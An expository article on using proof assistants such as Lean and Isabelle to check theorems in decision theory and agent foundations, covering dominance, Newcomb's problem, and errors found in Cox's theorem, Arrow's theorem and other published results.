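# Machine-checked proofs for decision theory and agent foundations

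## What does a proof assistant check, and which results are in question?

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematics in a formal language. Writing a result in such a language is called formalization. The program accepts a theorem only when every step of the proof follows from stated axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that in practice a computer checks them. Mathematicians have used proof assistants on the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem.

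Decision theory is the mathematical study of rational choice, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including agents that reason about themselves and one another. Both rely on theorems to settle what a rational agent would do, so an error in a proof or an unnoticed assumption directly affects the conclusion.

### A theorem about choice, in words and in Lean

Suppose someone must choose between two acts, a and b, without knowing which of several states the world is in. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by how probable each state is. If a has at least as much utility as b in every state, then a's expected utility is at least as high as b's. Decision theorists call this reasoning dominance.

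In symbols, let S be a finite set of states, p(s) the probability of state s, and u(a,s) the utility of act a in state s. If u(a,s) ≥ u(b,s) for every s in S, then

Σ p(s)·u(a,s) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(b,s),

where both sums run over all of S. The proof takes two steps. Probabilities are never negative, so multiplying both sides of u(a,s) ≥ u(b,s) by p(s) keeps the inequality the right way round. Adding up over the states gives the result.

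In Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, the same theorem looks roughly like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def EU {S : Type} [Fintype S] (p u : S → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  ∑ s, p s * u s

theorem dominance {S : Type} [Fintype S] (p ua ub : S → ℝ)
    (hp : ∀ s, 0 ≤ p s) (h : ∀ s, ub s ≤ ua s) :
    EU p ub ≤ EU p ua := by
  unfold EU
  apply Finset.sum_le_sum
  intro s _
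  exact mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (h s) (hp s)
```

The block that starts with `def` defines `EU`, the expected utility of a list of payoffs `u` under weights `p`. The statement of the theorem runs from `theorem` to `:=`. The hypothesis `hp` is that no weight is negative, and `h` is that act a's payoff is at least as large as act b's in every state. The proof follows the word `by` and consists of tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. The first tactic replaces `EU` with the sum it abbreviates, the second reduces the comparison of two sums to a comparison term by term, the third picks an arbitrary state, and the last multiplies an inequality by a non-negative number. The facts with long names are already proved in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

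The code doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1, because the proof never uses that assumption, though a textbook would state it out of habit. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists finding unused assumptions as one of the uses of formalization. However, the proof fails without the assumption `hp`, as it should, because a negative weight on some state can reverse the inequality.

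The tactics are only a convenience for the writer. Lean uses them to build a single expression, the proof term, which here is little more than the library fact about sums applied to the library fact about multiplication. Lean's logic treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. The hypothesis `h` is therefore a function that takes a state `s` and returns a proof that b's payoff in `s` is no greater than a's, so the last line can use `h s` like an ordinary value. Checking a proof means checking that its term has the type given in the statement.

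A proof assistant's kernel is the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proof terms. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). Users can rely on what tactics produce, even when the tactics are long, complicated and full of bugs, because the kernel checks every finished term. The developers of the Rocq Prover, another proof assistant, call this separation the de Bruijn criterion. A kernel may also have bugs, so Lean users can run a proof through several independently written kernels.

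Lean proofs can rely on three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal when each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets a mathematician treat related objects as one, just as pairs of natural numbers with the same difference become a single integer. Choice supplies an element of any type known to be non-empty, without specifying which. The command `#print axioms dominance` lists the axioms that the theorem `dominance` depends on, including those that enter through the library. Mathlib's real numbers use all three, so even this small theorem does.

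The same command also reveals gaps in a proof. A writer who cannot yet prove a step may type `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and continue. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the command then lists an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, for any theorem that depends on the gap, even one several files away. Writers can also add their own axioms, and two that contradict each other would allow a proof of anything, so readers check this list first.

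### The systems, their libraries and their authors

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit, has developed it since 2023. By Rothgang's count, Mathlib had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors. Its 28 maintainers decide what goes in. Mathlib is one connected body of mathematics, so theorems about probability and algebra use compatible definitions.

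The most common version of Isabelle is Isabelle/HOL, which works in higher-order logic and has a proof language, Isar, that reads almost like ordinary mathematical prose. Its users publish in the Archive of Formal Proofs. The editors run the archive like a scientific journal, with referees, according to its *About* page, and they continuously test every entry against the current release of Isabelle. The archive's *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas.

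HOL4 is one of a family of provers that grew out of Michael Gordon's work on higher-order logic. The University of Oxford's page *The HOL Theorem Prover for Higher Order Logic* lists hardware design, compilers and security among HOL's applications. Rocq, formerly called Coq, began in France in 1984, when Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet implemented a logic called the Calculus of Constructions. Its foundations are close to Lean's. Isabelle and HOL4 guard correctness with a special data type for theorems instead of a proof term. Only a few functions, one for each basic rule of inference, can create an object of that type, so every theorem in the system has been derived by those rules.

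How hard a result is to formalize often depends on what the library contains. Dominance takes four lines because Mathlib already has finite sums and ordered multiplication. For a result about infinite sequences of random events, or about what a formal theory can prove about itself, Mathlib may lack the supporting material, and building it can take more work than proving the target theorem.

AI systems now write a large share of the proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri 2026), an agent that wrote Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. In February 2026, the people formalizing the optimal sphere packing in eight dimensions merged more than 50,000 lines of AI-generated code (Freer and Subramanian). The timeline on the Lean FRO's *About* page includes Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September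 2026, and EconLib, the company Axiom's Lean library of economic theory, which is closer to decision theory. Around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Individual researchers can do this too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model. The accompanying tutorial, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor), has a basic set of prompts for papers of under 150 pages that need nothing beyond Mathlib. Autoformalization means that an AI system formalizes an ordinary text. The human author still has to read the definitions and the statement, and Liehr and colleagues put learning to read Lean ahead of learning to write it.

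### Decision theory and agent foundations

Decision theory derives rules of choice from axioms about preference. Its best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It applies to an agent whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), never prefers in a circle (transitivity), and does not reverse a preference abruptly when probabilities change a little (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, also leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged (independence). If these conditions hold, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

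The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern normally appear as hypotheses of the theorem, like `hp` and `h` above, rather than as axioms in the proof assistant's sense, so `#print axioms` would not list them. The kernel checks that expected utility follows if preferences satisfy the four conditions. A machine-checked proof does not settle whether a rational agent's preferences must satisfy them, which remains a philosophical dispute.

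Agent foundations starts from agents that differ from the chooser in a textbook. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, gives two central examples. The first is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: if a theory of arithmetic proves "if A is provable then A", it proves A. The second example is logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody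 has yet proved or refuted. It treats each statement as a stock and sets prices so that no trader working within a reasonable time limit can make unbounded profit at bounded risk.

The two subjects also differ in where their work appears. Decision theorists mostly write for refereed journals and academic presses. Much of the work in agent foundations has appeared as technical reports, preprints and posts on two connected discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, issued many of the early reports, and the long paper that introduced logical induction came out as a preprint in 2016. Exceptions include Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. But Levine still directs newcomers to an online repository of open problems,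 research agendas and pre-publication manuscripts. A forum post can attract expert criticism within hours, but nobody has a duty to check its proof line by line.

### What the dominance theorem leaves open

Newcomb's problem shows how much the interpretation of a correct theorem can matter. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the problem famous in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

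| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is measured in dollars, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in each column. The theorem therefore applies, with a as taking both boxes and b as taking one. Its conclusion holds for every possible p, so the expected utility of taking both boxes is exactly 1,000 higher whatever the probability that the box is full.

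We can instead use probabilities conditional on the act. Among players who take one box, that box is full 99% of the time, so their expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Among players who take both, it is full only 1% of the time, so their expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. On this calculation, taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

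The second calculation doesn't contradict the theorem, because it uses a different distribution for each act, while the theorem's conclusion, `EU p ub ≤ EU p ua`, has the same `p` on both sides. An attempt to prove the stronger claim `EU pb ub ≤ EU pa ua`, with separate weights for the two acts, would fail at the last step. For the state in which the box is full, Lean would require a proof that 0.99 × 1,000,000 is at most 0.01 × 1,001,000, or 990,000 ≤ 10,010. No choice of tactics can prove the stronger claim, because Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to it. Adding the hypothesis that `pa` and `pb` are equal would restore the theorem, but it would also assume what is in dispute.

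Causal decision theorists accept that assumption and evidential decision theorists reject it, though both can accept the checked theorem. Causal theorists argue that nothing the player does now can change whether the money is in the box, so the same probabilities should be used for both acts. Evidential theorists answer that the act is strong evidence about the contents, and that a player who ignores it throws away information worth almost a million dollars.

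Even with a single `p`, the act with the higher expected utility can depend on how someone chooses the states. Let the two states be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act the player takes. The payoffs for one box are then $1,000,000 and $0, and for two boxes $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act dominates the other, so the hypothesis `h` fails and the theorem does not apply. `EU` with the same `p` for both acts is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. A causal decision theorist will object that these are the wrong states, because the contents are already fixed and the player's own choice makes the prediction right or wrong. The objection is reasonable, but nothing in the code rules out these states, because `S` can be any finite type.

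## What errors have been found in results that were proved by hand?

The dominance theorem is correct, and decision theorists disagree only about when to apply it. Other published results about rational choice and belief had errors in the mathematics itself. Some theorems were false, some true theorems had gaps in their proofs, and some theorems lacked a hypothesis, so they were false as printed but became true once someone added the missing condition. A fourth kind of error is to conclude more from a correctly proved theorem than it supports. A proof assistant would catch the first three kinds but cannot detect the fourth.

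### Cox's theorem and its missing hypothesis

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that anyone who measures belief with numbers and follows a few rules of common sense must in effect be using probabilities. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman later called this the strongest argument for using standard probability theory. However, *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) showed that the result fails when there are finitely many possibilities.

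Cox writes Bel(V|U) for the strength of someone's belief in V given U, where U and V are sets of possibilities. He has two main rules. Belief in the opposite of V, given U, depends only on Bel(V|U). Belief in V and V′ together, given U, depends only on the belief in V given U and the belief in V′ given both V and U. If F is the function that combines these two numbers, then

Bel(V ∩ V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V ∩ U), Bel(V | U)).

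For probabilities, F is multiplication. Cox concluded that if F and the corresponding function for negation are smooth enough, then Bel is a probability expressed on a different scale, just as odds are.

The important step uses four nested sets, each inside the one before: U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ U₃ ⊇ U₄. Let x = Bel(U₄|U₃), y = Bel(U₃|U₂) and z = Bel(U₂|U₁). The rule gives two ways to compute the belief in U₄ given U₁, so F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z). Mathematicians call this property associativity. Multiplication has it, and Cox used it to show that F must be multiplication on another scale. But the nested sets establish the equation only for numbers that occur together as beliefs along some chain of sets, and the rest of the proof needs it for all numbers. In Lean, with `Bel V U` for the belief in V given U, these are two different statements:

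```lean
-- what the nested sets establish
∀ U₁ U₂ U₃ U₄ : Set W, U₄ ⊆ U₃ → U₃ ⊆ U₂ → U₂ ⊆ U₁ → U₃.Nonempty →
  F (Bel U₄ U₃) (F (Bel U₃ U₂) (Bel U₂ U₁)) =
  F (F (Bel U₄ U₃) (Bel U₃ U₂)) (Bel U₂ U₁)

-- what the rest of the proof uses
∀ x y z : ℝ, F x (F y z) = F (F x y) z
```

A finite domain has only finitely many chains of sets, so most triples of numbers never occur. Halpern's counterexample relies on this, using a domain of twelve points in four groups of three. Each point has a weight, and belief is initially ordinary probability, proportional to weight. In the table, a, b and c are the three points of a group.

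| Group | Weights of a, b, c | a, given {a,b} | {a,b}, given the group | a, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19 |

In each row, Cox's rule requires F to turn the third and fourth entries into the last one. Halpern then makes a tiny change to group 4. Whenever the belief is conditional on a set that contains the whole group, a small weight, δ × 10¹⁸, moves from a to b. The combined weight of a and b stays the same, so 5/19 does not change. Nor does 3/5, because {a,b} does not contain the whole group. Only the last entry changes, to (3 − δ)/19. With x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, the two sides of the associativity equation are now

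F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19,

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

Therefore, no associative F can fit these beliefs. If some rescaling g turned Bel into a probability, F could be the function that applies g to x and y, multiplies the results and applies the inverse of g to the product. That function is associative, so no such g exists. Cox's rules still hold, because no chain of sets in the domain has the beliefs 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in that order. Most of the remaining proof shows that an infinitely differentiable, increasing F fits all the beliefs that do occur.

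The same twelve-point counterexample refutes a theorem about comparisons of the form "V given U is at least as probable as V′ given U′" in Terrence Fine's 1973 book. It also refutes three later variants of Cox's theorem by AI researchers. Halpern notes that Jean-Claude Falmagne had reported a similar error in a utility model of choice in 1981, and that Falmagne knew of at least two more in psychology.

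Paul Snow replied in 1998, after an early version of the counterexample had appeared at a conference, that Cox had noticed the problem and, at one point in the 1946 paper, assumed associativity for all numbers. In a follow-up note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern admitted to a "glaring inaccuracy" but argued that correcting it made Cox's theorem no more convincing. Associativity is a strong assumption, and the proof also needs two equations about belief in negations to hold for numbers that may never occur as beliefs. Cox never listed his assumptions in one place. If he had written the theorem in Lean, they would all have been in the statement, and Snow and Halpern could have disagreed only about whether they were reasonable.

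Cox's theorem can be repaired in several ways, each of which requires further assumptions. Jeff Paris had already published a rigorous proof in 1994. He assumed that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of nested sets has degrees of belief as close to them as one likes. No finite domain satisfies this, so his theorem does not apply even to a roll of two dice. Halpern's note gives two ways around this difficulty. One adds irrelevant events, such as endless coin tosses, to the domain, and the other requires a single F to work across a large family of domains. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) instead requires that the rules still hold when someone imagines the same experiment repeated, and its version of the theorem covers the dice. Halpern did not think these problems counted against probability, which has many other justifications.

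### Two more theorems with conditions that were too weak

Two theorems that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published in 2001 were false without stronger axioms. They were part of a theory about people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Such a person may prefer a larger menu if they are unsure of their future tastes, or a smaller one if they fear temptation. The theory's theorems gave axioms under which a person acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes, called subjective states, and judged a menu by the best item it offers in each state. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) corrected the two false theorems.

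Jacob Sagi found the counterexample to one of them. It has two states and three items. Item a has utility 0 in both states, b has 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and c has 2 in both. A person values a menu by multiplying its best utility in the first state by its best utility in the second. The menu {a} is then worth 0 × 0 = 0, and {a,b} is worth 0 × 1 = 0. According to the theorem, a menu that is better in one state and no worse in the other must be strictly preferred, but this person is indifferent between {a} and {a,b}.

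The error came from a footnote about one of the axioms. Under that axiom, if a menu is strictly better than a smaller menu contained in it, it stays strictly better after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third menu. According to the footnote, the same must then be true of indifference. Sagi's person satisfies the axiom and is indifferent between {a} and {a,b}, but mixing each half and half with {c} gives menus worth 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so the person is no longer indifferent. The corrected axiom covers indifference explicitly.

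Christopher Chambers noticed the other error, which was in a theorem giving conditions under which the value of a menu is a weighted sum over states. The proof assumed without justification that a certain function was continuous. Dekel and colleagues built a counterexample from an infinite sequence of tastes, the nth of which lies at distance 1/n² from a fixed taste s*. For each taste in the sequence, they subtract the utility of the menu's best item under s* from the utility of its best item under that taste, and the menu's value is the sum of these differences. The nth difference is at most 1/n² in size, so the sum is finite and varies continuously with the menu.

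If an added item raises the best utility under s* by a small amount ε but does not raise it under the first N tastes, each of those N terms falls by ε. No later term rises, so the value of the menu falls by at least Nε. N can be as large as one likes if ε is small enough, so no fixed multiple of ε limits the change in value, as one always would under a weighted sum over states. The repair adds an axiom that imposes such a limit. The original axioms are enough when there are finitely many states, or when the person never minds having a larger menu.

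A proof assistant would have rejected both proofs. The claim in the footnote would have needed a proof, and Sagi's example shows that it cannot be proved. The continuity assumption would have remained an unproved goal.

Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem, about combining individual rankings into a group ranking, in 1951, and Julian Blau showed in 1957 that it was false as stated. Arrow had required that voters be free to rank some set of three alternatives in any order, but he ruled out only a dictator over all the alternatives. In one counterexample, every voter must rank w either first or last but may order x, y and z freely. The first voter alone determines the group's order of x, y and z, and the second alone determines whether w comes first or last. Neither is a dictator over all four alternatives, and the rule meets Arrow's other conditions. In the second edition of his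 book, in 1963, Arrow required that voters be free to rank all the alternatives in any order.

### A false claim about prediction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses a function M that gives higher probability to sequences with simple explanations. M is universal, which means that for any predictor in a very large class, M gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the predictor gives it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, M's predictions converge to those of μ with probability 1.

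"With probability 1" allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. Per Martin-Löf defined an individual sequence as random if, roughly, it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Almost every sequence is random in this sense, but convergence with probability 1 does not guarantee that M converges on every random sequence. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi gave proofs that M does so in a 1997 textbook and a 2000 paper. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, found errors in both proofs and showed that the claim is false for some universal M.

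The shorter conference version, *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004), explains the construction for a fair coin. It builds a sequence α one digit at a time. The nth digit is 0 if M assigns a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ to the sequence so far followed by 0, and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n digits of α then never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the coin's probability for them, so α is random. Programs can approximate M from below, so they can approximate α too. Hutter and Muchnik use the approximations to define another predictor, ν, which gives the beginnings of α plenty of probability but whose predictions along α do not converge to one half. A mixture of ν and M is universal, and its predictions along α still do not converge to one half if ν's share is large enough.

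Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal M converges on every random sequence. They constructed a predictor that does, but it is not universal. A proof assistant would have rejected the erroneous proofs, but a true theorem can have a faulty proof, so showing that the claim was false took a new idea.

### A correct theorem about AIXI

Marcus Hutter also designed AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts using Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. He proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of a certain large class and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in that class, including one that always takes the same action, so Hutter's result doesn't favour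 AIXI over any other policy.

Suppose a rival policy does better than some policy π in one environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history of actions and observations. The class also contains an environment that leads both policies to that point, then gives the highest reward forever to an agent that acts as π does and nothing to an agent that acts differently. The rival does worse than π there, so it is not at least as good as π in every environment. Leike and Hutter point out that this environment needs only finitely many states, so the criterion still rules out no policy when the class is restricted to simpler environments.

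Lean would accept Hutter's original theorem, since it is true. A search for unused assumptions would not have raised a warning either, because his proof uses the fact that AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, although the conclusion holds without it. A better safeguard is to try to prove that some policy is not Pareto optimal. That attempt would fail, which would suggest that the definition excludes no policy.

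### Gaps in the proofs of true theorems

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 2026 Axiom Math's verification system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved. According to the Fortune story *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the gap, and they replied that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it. The headline is too strong, because the theorem is true, and Axiom Math's repository *Agree to Disagree* contains a complete Lean proof.

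Formalization revealed a more serious gap in pure mathematics. A group is a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of AI agents formalized this proof in 24 days. While doing so, they found counterexamples to an assertion in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the full proof depends on.

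The published proof of the unbalanced group theorem was wrong for 40 years, although the theorem is true and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) explains the theorem in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The odd core of a finite group is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. For any element that gives the identity when applied twice, the elements that commute with it form a group with its own odd core. The original group is unbalanced if, for some choice of that element, this second odd core does not lie inside the first. The theorem classifies all unbalanced groups.

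### How common are errors?

The cases from decision theory and agent foundations cannot show a rate of error, because nobody has counted how many comparable results were read as carefully and turned out to be sound. Most of the cases concern famous results, which many experts read closely, and each is on record only because somebody published a correction. Adding the errors discussed later, a refuted example about agents with bounded proof search and slips that people found while formalizing voting theorems, would not help. The problem is worse for results published on forums. An author can correct a post by editing it, so few published corrections there are not evidence that errors are rare.

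The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups gives a better count of errors, because the formalizers had to make every step of a complete proof work. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. Axiom Math counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages or 15 articles. None of them made the classification false. This rate may not hold in decision theory, where proofs are much shorter and more depends on the choice of axioms.

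*FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate project to formalize group theory, found an error in Bertram Huppert's standard textbook. A theorem there lists the subgroups of an important family of groups, and one entry requires a number t to divide both (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1, when t should divide pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d. The project also found problems in the sources for an older theorem that another team had already formalized in Rocq. That team may have met the same problems. If formalizers repair errors without reporting them, a count of published corrections will underestimate the number of errors, even for results that have a machine-checked proof.

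In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes running a few dozen published papers through AI systems. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in his own 2023 paper, where a proof misdescribed a property of certain functions. If "a few dozen" means 36, about one paper in seven had a mistake. This is not an estimate for mathematics as a whole, because he chose papers in areas that interested him and the AI may have missed errors.

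AI-written proofs have errors as well. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects people to find more errors.

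None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, as Xena notes. This is very weak evidence that formalization works, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code. Even if the code made no difference, a single error would occur in a manuscript without it more often than not.

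## Which theorems about rational preference and belief have been checked?

Researchers have formalized the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in both Isabelle and Lean. To state it exactly, write p ≽ q when an agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, p ≻ q when it strictly prefers p, and p ~ q when it is indifferent. Write αp + (1 − α)r for the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Completeness and transitivity make ≽ a ranking of all the lotteries, with ties allowed but no circles. The other two axioms are:

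- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1.
- Independence: if 0 < α ≤ 1, then p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function u on outcomes, and the converse also holds.

### The proof by calibration

Suppose an agent prefers prize A to prize B, and B to prize C. A high enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than B, and a low enough chance is worse. Continuity and independence imply that some chance in between is exactly as good as B. If that chance is 0.7, set u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0.

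An even chance of A or C has expected utility 0.5, so the agent should prefer B, and the axioms require this. B is as good as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. Both lotteries give at least a 0.5 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, and the remaining 0.2 goes to A in one and to C in the other. By independence, the agent prefers the one where it goes to A.

Independence is also why utilities are averaged. In an even chance of B or C, the agent can replace B with the lottery that is as good as B, which gives a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise C. The agent then has a 0.35 chance of A and otherwise gets C, and 0.35 is the average of the utilities of B and C, 0.7 and 0. Any lottery over finitely many prizes can be reduced in this way to a lottery between the best prize and the worst, and the chance of the best prize is the original lottery's expected utility.

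The function u is unique except for its scale and origin. Any function v that represents the same preferences must give B the same value as the 0.7 lottery, so v(B) = 0.7·v(A) + 0.3·v(C). The values of A and C can be any two numbers with v(A) > v(C), and they determine all the other values. For example, if v(A) = 5 and v(C) = 1, then v(B) = 3.8 and v = 4u + 1. The step from C to B is 70% of the step from C to A for every such v, but the ratio of two prizes' values depends on the choice of origin, so calling one prize twice as good as another is meaningless.

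### The versions in Isabelle and Lean

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves both directions of the theorem in Isabelle/HOL. It represents lotteries using Isabelle's type for probability mass functions and includes only those whose possible outcomes all lie in a given set. The theorem requires that set to be finite and non-empty.

Parsert and Kaliszyk introduce each assumption only when the proof needs it, which shows which results depend on which assumptions. Completeness, transitivity and independence are enough to prove that moving probability towards a preferred lottery improves a mixture. They then add finiteness to guarantee a best and a worst prize, and add continuity last, for the calibration itself. They also had to prove that an agent who is indifferent between p and q stays indifferent when p and q form the second part of a mixture instead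 of the first, because their independence axiom always puts the common lottery second. They remark that this lemma never appears in the literature.

Their continuity axiom differs from the one above in assuming directly that whenever p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. The two versions are equivalent for an agent that satisfies the other axioms, but this one makes the proof shorter. The entry also shows that multiplying u by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, but it does not prove that u is unique up to scale and origin.

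One theorem in the entry, `is_linear`, is much weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that for any two lotteries and any mixing probability, some function u gives the mixture the weighted average of the two lotteries' values, which is trivial because the function that is 0 everywhere does this. The main theorem is unaffected, because an earlier lemma proves the property for the utility function that the proof constructs.

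Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the theorem, including uniqueness, in Lean. Li defines a lottery as a function from a finite set of outcomes to non-negative real numbers that sum to 1. Li splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and another for indifference, so that a proof can use whichever applies. Li then proves that the two together are equivalent to the usual axiom. Li also tries to derive the calibration probability from a continuity axiom about strict preference, by taking the greatest lower bound of all the chances that are better than q.

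However, the continuity axiom printed in Li's paper is too strong. Whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, it requires one mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q and another to be strictly worse, even when q is p. An agent that prefers A to C would then have to prefer some gamble between A and C to getting A for certain. Li's Claim 5.1 proves the opposite, that A is strictly better than any such gamble. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all the printed axioms, and any constant function is a utility function for that agent.

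Lean accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the preference axioms. `#print axioms` wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those axioms are hypotheses of the theorem, not Lean axioms. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r and treating ties separately fixes the problem. The calibration probability is 1 if q is as good as p, and 0 if q is as good as r. The rest of Li's argument then works, and the uniqueness argument doesn't use continuity.

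Trying to prove in Lean that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies the axioms would have exposed the mistake. Li writes that the paper's experiments checked all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence. Parsert and Kaliszyk could not have missed the same mistake, because one direction of their theorem is that every expected-utility maximiser satisfies the axioms.

Li's prose also contains an arithmetic error in a rescaling example, where multiplying a utility of 0.7 by 4 and adding 1 gives 3.5 instead of 3.8. Lean checks only the code, and some of the paper's later code isn't a proof. The function meant to recover utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, and Li assumes a claim about learned reward models as a Lean axiom instead of proving it.

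### Preferences over options with several attributes

Options often have several attributes, such as a flat's size and location. An additive representation gives each attribute its own function and ranks options by the sum V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ). The attributes can also be an act's outcomes in each possible state of the world. Expected utility is then the special case in which the function for state s is p(s)·u(x).

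Some sensible-looking preferences have no additive representation. Suppose someone scores flats from 0 to 2 for size and for location, and ranks them as follows, with higher numbers for better flats.

| | Location 0 | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Size 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Size 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

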